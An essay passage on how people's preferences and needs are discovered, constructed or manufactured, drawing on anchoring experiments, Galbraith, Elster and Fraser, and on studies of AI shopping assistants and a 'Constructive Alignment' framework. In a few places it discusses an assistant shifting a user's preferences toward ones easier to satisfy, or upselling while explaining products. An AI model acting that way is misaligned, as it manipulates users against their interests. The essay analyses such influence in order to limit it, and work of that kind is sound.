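The main problem was uncovering the user's preferences, rather than searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time on average when it received all the preferences at the start, compared with 27.6% when it had to uncover them. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions could uncover every preference, but 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations.

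None of the models offered technical explanations without being asked, so the users never formed preferences on credence features. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions, and a fifth of its questions only asked users to confirm what they had already said. Sometimes the assistant recommended the right item but the user didn't choose it. With GPT-5.2, the target was among the five recommended items of clothing 65% of the time, but users picked it only 56% of the time.

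When the researchers replaced the assistants' descriptions of example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Giving assistants the user's past ratings didn't help much. These results suggest some of the failure came from how the models used the conversation, and newer models, or the same ones with better instructions, might do considerably better.

Although Saracay and colleagues say that users construct their preferences, each simulated user starts with a target that determines what she will prefer on every feature. The assistant can help her discover these preferences but can't change them. CoPref's users are therefore closer to Cyert and DeGroot's agent, who is uncertain about a fixed utility function, than to people whose aims change. The benchmark needs a fixed target to score the assistants, so it can't detect an assistant that talks people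 into wanting something else.

Real users don't follow a script, but tests with them are harder to score. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2024) built an assistant called CARE that asks follow-up questions and lists the user's needs in a separate panel, where she can correct them. Someone planning five days in Hawaii would see her budget and preferred kind of hotel beside the plan. Of 22 participants, 16 preferred CARE to an ordinary chatbot, and many said it made them think of things they hadn't considered. They judged the experience of planning, so the study doesn't show whether CARE would have led to better holidays.

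### Whose side the assistant is on

*ACCORD* and CoShop judge an assistant by how well it serves the user, and neither gives it a stake in what the user buys. A shop's assistant could have such a stake, as the garage does. If the shop earns more on boots with deep treads, explaining lug depth is also a chance to sell them, and a customer who has just learned the term can't easily tell whether the advice is honest. The professor who hears about rewiring from her builder has the same difficulty.

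Liability was the more effective protection in the laboratory, but it worked by preventing sellers from providing too little. A hiker whose boots slip on wet rock can complain, but if the shop sells her better boots than she needs, she will walk comfortably and may never find out that she didn't need them.

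## Whether the need was discovered, created or suppressed

A hiker who has just bought expensive boots may say she now sees that she needed them. She could be wrong even if the shop told her nothing false. She may have had no preference about boots until a sales assistant asked for one, or the shop's advertising may have given her a want that only the shop could satisfy. People can also be wrong when they deny a need. Someone who could never afford proper boots may have stopped wanting to walk in the hills, and may sincerely say she doesn't miss it.

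### Prices from a social security number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reported six experiments suggesting that people often make up their valuations on the spot. In one, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would pay it for each product, and then stated the most they would pay. They knew either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students with digits in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

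Those digits have nothing to do with keyboards, so the two groups can't both have been reporting what a keyboard was already worth to them. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if someone had no earlier preference and formed one when asked or while choosing. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues explain this mixture by suggesting that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If he happens to agree to $25, he will offer more than $25 for a better bottle. His answers will then look like those of someone who always knew what wine was worth to him.

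The students might just have known too little about the products, so in the other experiments people sampled an unpleasant experience, usually a loud, high-pitched noise, before they valued it. They answered a hypothetical question containing an arbitrary number, such as whether they would listen again for 10 cents. Then they named the lowest payment they would accept or, in the last row of the table, the longest noise they would endure to avoid a drink of vinegar and Gatorade.

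| What people valued | Arbitrary numbers | Average after the low number | Average after the high number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noises of 10 to 60 seconds | 10 or 50 cents | 40 cents | 60 cents |
| Noises ten times as long | Social security digits below or above the median | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| A 60-second noise, at auction | 10 cents or $1 | 67 cents | $2.11 |
| Avoiding the drink | 1 or 3 minutes | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

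People sensibly asked for more money to hear longer noises, but the two groups had started with different numbers, and nine rounds of practice didn't bring their prices closer together. At the auctions, bidders within each group came to agree with each other, but prices still differed between groups. In a further experiment, everyone eventually saw 10, 50 and 90 cents, but those who saw 90 cents first still asked for 63 cents at the end, compared with 45 cents for those who saw 10 cents first.

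However, the arbitrary numbers didn't affect how people ranked the noise against other annoyances. On average, people ranked five minutes of it between just missing a bus and buying spoiled milk. This suggests that construction affects how much people say they want something more than whether they want it. If Mara says she must have six hours of company a week, the six may come from the first contract her employer showed her, even if she has always preferred lunch with colleagues to lunch alone. But the same researchers, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, later reported in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people sometimes couldn't tell whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it.

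Later studies cast doubt on the size of these effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak effects for ordinary products and none for lotteries. Another replication found a much smaller effect than the original, but the research blog Data Colada calculated that the replication was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), a review of 53 studies, describes strong early results followed by weaker and less consistent ones. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers many kinds of judgement, reports a large effect overall but smaller or no effects when the numbers are random or people have incentives to answer well. Both conditions applied to the students bidding for keyboards, so their results probably exaggerate how easily a random number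 can change a valuation.

### Whether practice reveals a preference or shapes one

The economist Charles Plott had proposed a more optimistic view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) describes Plott's discovered preference hypothesis as the view that people have stable, coherent preferences but may not act on them in unfamiliar situations. With enough practice and good enough incentives, they discover those preferences. On this view, the students' odd prices were beginners' mistakes.

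The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott used psychology to explain mistakes but treated rational choices as needing no explanation. Kahneman compared this to studying only optical illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they take blur as a sign of distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. Similarly, a habit of comparing each price with the previous one could produce both sensible and silly choices.

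In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden use the term "shaping" for the rival explanation, that traders adjust their preferences to the prices they see. If so, traders' valuations may stabilise with practice even though the traders haven't discovered anything. Both explanations predict that valuations will move towards market prices, so observing that movement isn't enough to tell them apart.

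*Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) separated the two possibilities by finding cases in which a trader has no mistake to learn from. Suppose Mara owns a lottery ticket that is worth £6 to her. She names the lowest price she would accept, and the market price depends on what everybody names. If she asks for £9 and the market price is £7, she misses a chance to sell a £6 ticket for £7. That mistake gives her a reason to ask for less next time, which brings her closer to both the market price and the ticket's true value to her.

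But suppose she asks for £6 and the price is £12. She sells for £12, as she should. If she asks for £8 in the next round, the missed-chance explanation doesn't apply, and the high price has probably shaped her valuation.

In this experiment, 204 students traded lotteries over 24 rounds. Some of them faced prices so favourable or unfavourable that misjudging a lottery cost them nothing, but their valuations still moved towards the prices. The researchers then put these students in markets where misjudgements did cost money, and the effect sometimes weakened but didn't disappear. Isoni and colleagues conclude that people have underlying preferences of some kind, which irrelevant prices can influence for a long time.

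Other results also point to something between the two views. Sugden reports that people often kept violating expected utility theory after repeated, paid practice. In another experiment, Sugden and others found that practice reduced the gap between what people would pay for a thing and what they would accept to sell it, but didn't remove preference reversals, in which someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they rejected. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) say in *Constructing Stable Preferences* that most researchers accept a middle position, in which people construct preferences when they are new to something.

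Mara's employer could run a similar test by starting half of its new staff on one office day a week and the other half on four, then letting everyone choose after six months. If both groups settled on about two days, their starting points probably wouldn't explain that preference. If each group stayed near its starting point, that would suggest the starting point had shaped what they wanted. The groups would have to work separately so that they didn't influence each other, as the bidders at the auctions agreed only because they saw each other's bids.

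A person could need something even if their preference for it was wholly constructed. The number of office days Mara asks for could depend on her employer's first offer, but that offer is much less likely to determine how badly she sleeps after a week alone.

### Wants that producers create

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith imagined a man whom demons torment every morning with a craving for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons came uninvited, finding him the goods he craved would make sense. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and the search for goods stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed fewer demons instead of more goods.

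Galbraith thought that in rich economies the process that satisfies wants also creates them, because companies advertise what they make and people want what their neighbours have bought. If so, producing more doesn't necessarily leave anyone better off. According to Econlib, Galbraith objected to treating a want as urgent if it didn't originate with the person who had it, but not to satisfying frivolous or even immoral wants.

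Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that people wouldn't want most of the comforts of civilisation if they had never seen anyone enjoy them, but he denied that this made such wants unimportant. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, but we don't conclude that literature is worthless. Hayek also argued that producers influence what a customer wants, but no single producer determines it, because many compete for her.

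Hayek is right that a learned want can still matter. Mara may have learned to enjoy office lunches from her first colleagues, but this wouldn't show that she can do without company. His reply doesn't resolve the narrower problem in the demons example, which is that satisfying a created want may only remove a discomfort that came with it. A novel can give a reader something she didn't have before, but an advertisement that makes her ashamed of her coat may lead her to spend £200 to feel as comfortable as she did the day before.

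The same product can meet an existing need in one person and create a new one in another. Steve Jobs said in 1998 that people often don't know what they want until you show it to them. The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* treats the demand for Apple's products as the kind that Galbraith criticised. But someone who was always getting lost needed a map in her pocket long before she saw a phone with one, so the phone met a relative need she already had. Her neighbour, who never got lost, may have bought one because everybody else did.

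Producers can also create real needs by changing people's circumstances. If most of a town's residents buy cars and the local shops move to the ring road, someone who got by without a car may now need one to buy food. The car industry helped create that need, but she will still go hungry if she ignores it.

### Preferences that shrink to fit

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, preferences that have shrunk to fit what a person can get. The change happens without her noticing and spares her the frustration of wanting what she can't have. Elster contrasts it with deliberately changing one's desires, as someone might do by taking up a cheaper hobby after losing his job.

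If the home job had been the only one within reach of Mara's village, she might after a year have stopped wanting company and started saying she had never been very sociable. She might also have come to think that five hours of sleep a night was normal. Her not wanting company would then be no evidence that she didn't need it, because she would have stopped wanting it either way.

Amartya Sen gave an example of people who complain less than their circumstances would suggest. In a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine, almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Very few of the widows did, although they were among the most deprived people in the region.

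Elster suggests that adaptation is easier to reverse than learning. If Mara moved to a city, came to love company, and lost interest in it again as soon as she returned to the village, she was probably adapting each time. If she still wanted company after she returned, she had probably learned something by living in both places. This evidence is useful, but it is available only if she has tried both lives, and people with adaptive preferences have often had only one.

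Outsiders can use this idea to overrule anyone who disagrees with them. If Mara says she is lonely, they agree that she needs company, but if she says she is happy, they say she has adapted to being alone. Uma Narayan criticised this way of thinking about women in Old Delhi who wore the veil. Many of them found it uncomfortable, but they also valued the respect it brought them and knew what they would lose by giving it up. They had accepted a compromise because their options were limited, and an observer would have been wrong to assume they had lost the ability to want anything else.

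To claim that someone has adapted to her situation, we need evidence beyond her acceptance of it. An outsider who thought the village Mara needed company would have to point to something else, such as how well she sleeps. Even then, the outsider would have a reason to offer her company or campaign for a bus to the nearest town, but not a right to move her there.

### Who gets to interpret a need

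The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that people should interpret their needs in open discussion. They understand what they need through words and values they share with others, so nobody can revise those interpretations entirely alone. In such a discussion, anyone affected can take part, question any claim and express their own needs, and nobody can use threats or rank to settle the matter.

Discussion can reveal needs that people overlook in private. On her own, Mara might have blamed her restlessness on laziness. Hearing three other people who worked at home describe the same restlessness would give her reason to look for a common cause. A group can also supply a missing word. Before feminists introduced the term "sexual harassment", many women had no easy way to explain what they needed protection from.

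Agreement doesn't make a claim of need true. A ship's crew with scurvy in 1700 needed vitamin C, but they could have discussed their needs freely and as equals without anyone mentioning it. Discussion does more to settle which needs a community should meet first, or whether a choir and an office meet a need equally well.

Nancy Fraser pointed out in 1989 that discussions about people's needs rarely take place between equals. Almost everybody agrees that homeless people need shelter, but this leaves open whether they need a warm grating that the police will let them sleep on, a bed in a hostel or a permanent home. The most powerful groups often answer this question, and they may present their answer as a technical matter that only experts can comment on.

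Fraser's example is the movement for refuges for battered women. The activists who started it thought the women needed safety, but also wages, housing and a change in the relations between men and women. Once local governments began to fund refuges, social workers increasingly treated the women as clients who needed therapy. A woman with the same injuries could expect different kinds of help depending on how her needs were interpreted.

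An employer could do this to Mara without lying to her. If it asked staff who worked at home which wellbeing app they needed, she could answer honestly without having a chance to say that she needed company. For Fraser, a good interpretation of needs is one that people reach by a fair and democratic process and that doesn't leave some groups worse off than others. This is a sensible standard for deciding what the employer should provide, but whether Mara needs company doesn't depend on whether the process was fair.

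### Governing how a system changes people

An assistant that talks to Mara every day could influence her more steadily than a survey could. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that efforts to align AI systems with what people want should account for preferences that form partly through interaction, including with the assistant. An assistant could therefore satisfy Mara's preferences by changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy.

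They think this influence is impossible to avoid, so they want designers to govern it. Their model separates what an assistant does from how it presents information, frames options and asks questions, which designers and institutions decide. The assistant should aim for the user's well-being over time, within five limits. It shouldn't set her immediate wants against her longer-term values. She should be able to look back and endorse what happened. It shouldn't change her preferences too much, or make her more mistaken about the facts they rest on. It should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

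For the limit on change, they compare her expected preferences with the assistant to those she would have under some baseline, such as very little intervention:

total influence = Σ distance(expected preferences with the assistant, expected preferences under the baseline), summed over all periods.

Suppose that if the assistant did very little, Mara would value a day with colleagues at 2 in each of the next three weeks. With the assistant, she values it at 3, then 4, then 5. The distances are 1, 2 and 3, so the total is 6. If the designers allowed a total of 8 but no more than 2 in any week, the assistant would break the weekly limit in the third week.

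The numbers would be the same whether the assistant had flattered her into wanting an office job or truthfully pointed out that she slept better after meetings. The limit on factual mistakes helps to separate the two cases, but the limit on change would still block the truthful assistant. Designers could avoid this by using a different baseline, such as a candid friend. The friend would also have mentioned her sleep, so the distances might be close to zero. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the context, and suggest a human tutor as one possibility in education.

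They also acknowledge that a baseline without intervention works badly when people's existing preferences already reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. It would also work badly for the Mara who had adapted to her village, since an assistant that left her alone would score perfectly. *Constructive Alignment* is an outline, and leaves open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits. One strength is that it counts objective aspects of well-being as well as satisfied preferences, so it can represent a need that the user doesn't believe she has. But the assistant can't observe her well-being directly, and it needs a way to tell whether she has discovered a need or acquired a want.

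### Testing a claimed discovery

In the 1920s, advertisements for the mouthwash Listerine warned readers that they might have bad breath without knowing it, because even their friends wouldn't tell them. This was a claim about an unrecognised need, and it was presumably true of some readers. Suppose it was false of a man called Ben, whose breath had never bothered anyone. After reading the advertisement, he began to stand further away from people. He bought the mouthwash, felt better, and now says he had needed it for years. Mara makes a similar claim about her need for company.

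If Mara and Ben are right about their needs, going without should normally have harmed them before they thought of those needs. Mara passes this test because she was sleeping badly and buying unnecessary stamps before she had any theory about why. Ben had no trouble until he read the advertisement. He may disagree, because he now remembers a woman who left a dinner early and feels sure his breath was the reason. Mara's memory might be just as selective, so notes, messages and receipts from the time are better evidence than either person's memory.

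This test can miss real needs. Tom needed to exercise his knee years before he would have had trouble walking, and Sarah's lack of protein caused no symptoms she could feel. The test can also count the wrong thing as a need, because a mattress could have caused Mara's bad nights.

Another test is whether Mara and Ben improve once they have what they say they need. Suppose each rates their comfort in life out of 10. Mara was at 7 in her old office job, fell to 4 at home and returned to 7 in a new office. Ben was at 7 before he saw the advertisement, fell to 4 afterwards and returned to 7 when he started using mouthwash. Both improved by 3 points, so improvement alone can't distinguish Mara's case from Ben's.

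The two cases differ in what caused the fall. If a friend convinced Ben that his breath was fine, he would probably return to 7 without any mouthwash, because his belief was the whole problem. Convincing Mara that she didn't need company probably wouldn't help her sleep.

Expectations can also produce an improvement. Ben's friend could test for this by secretly filling the bottle with coloured water and seeing whether he felt just as confident. Mara can't be tested this way because she would know she was in an office, but she slept well after her weekly meetings before she suspected that company was the reason, which is hard to explain by expectation. An improvement doesn't establish a need, since a holiday in Italy would improve most people's month whether or not they needed one. The test might also miss a real need if help came too late, or if noise in the new office gave Mara another reason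 to sleep badly.

They could also find out how they came to believe in the need, and ask whether they still stand by it. Mara would learn that she had noticed a pattern in her own evenings, and would probably be satisfied. Ben would learn that a copywriter had wanted to sell mouthwash. He might feel foolish and stop, which would suggest that the want was manufactured. Franklin and colleagues point out that people have preferences about how their preferences form, and many would reject one formed by a process they weren't aware of.

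But Ben might say that he likes the taste, and he would then have endorsed a want without showing that he needed anything. Mara could make the opposite mistake. If she learned that her employer had sent her an article about loneliness to fill its office, she might reject the idea in annoyance, even though she would still sleep badly alone. Someone with adaptive preferences may also approve of the upbringing that taught her to expect very little.

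People cannot always say which of their conflicting choices is really theirs. In his correspondence with Sugden, Kahneman said that they often recognise one as closer to their true self. For example, someone who has lost a theatre ticket may refuse to buy another, but change her mind when she considers that she would still buy one if she had lost the same amount of cash. In other cases, people may choose differently depending on whether a medical programme is described by the lives it saves or the lives lost, and then have no idea which choice is really theirs. Sugden doubts whether people have a true self at all in this sense. If Mara preferred home when she was rested and the office when she was lonely, asking which preference she endorsed might only reveal how she felt that day.

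The last test is whether the want lasts after the influence stops. If Listerine stopped advertising and Ben forgot about his breath within a month, the advertisements were probably sustaining his want. Mara would probably still want to go in to the office if her employer stopped mentioning it.

Stability is weak evidence, though, because arbitrary influences can last. The people who saw 90 cents first still asked for more money after seeing the lower numbers, and Ben could easily gargle every morning for 40 years out of habit. A person can also lose sight of a real need when nobody reminds her of it, as Mara might if the weekly meetings ended. Watching whether the harm returned would be more informative than watching whether the want did.

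In the case where Mara had adapted to her village, neither endorsement nor the stability of her wants would help, because she would sincerely and steadily say that she was fine. Her friends could still compare how she slept after a few days with visitors and after a few days alone, but only if she agreed to the visits, and she might reasonably refuse.
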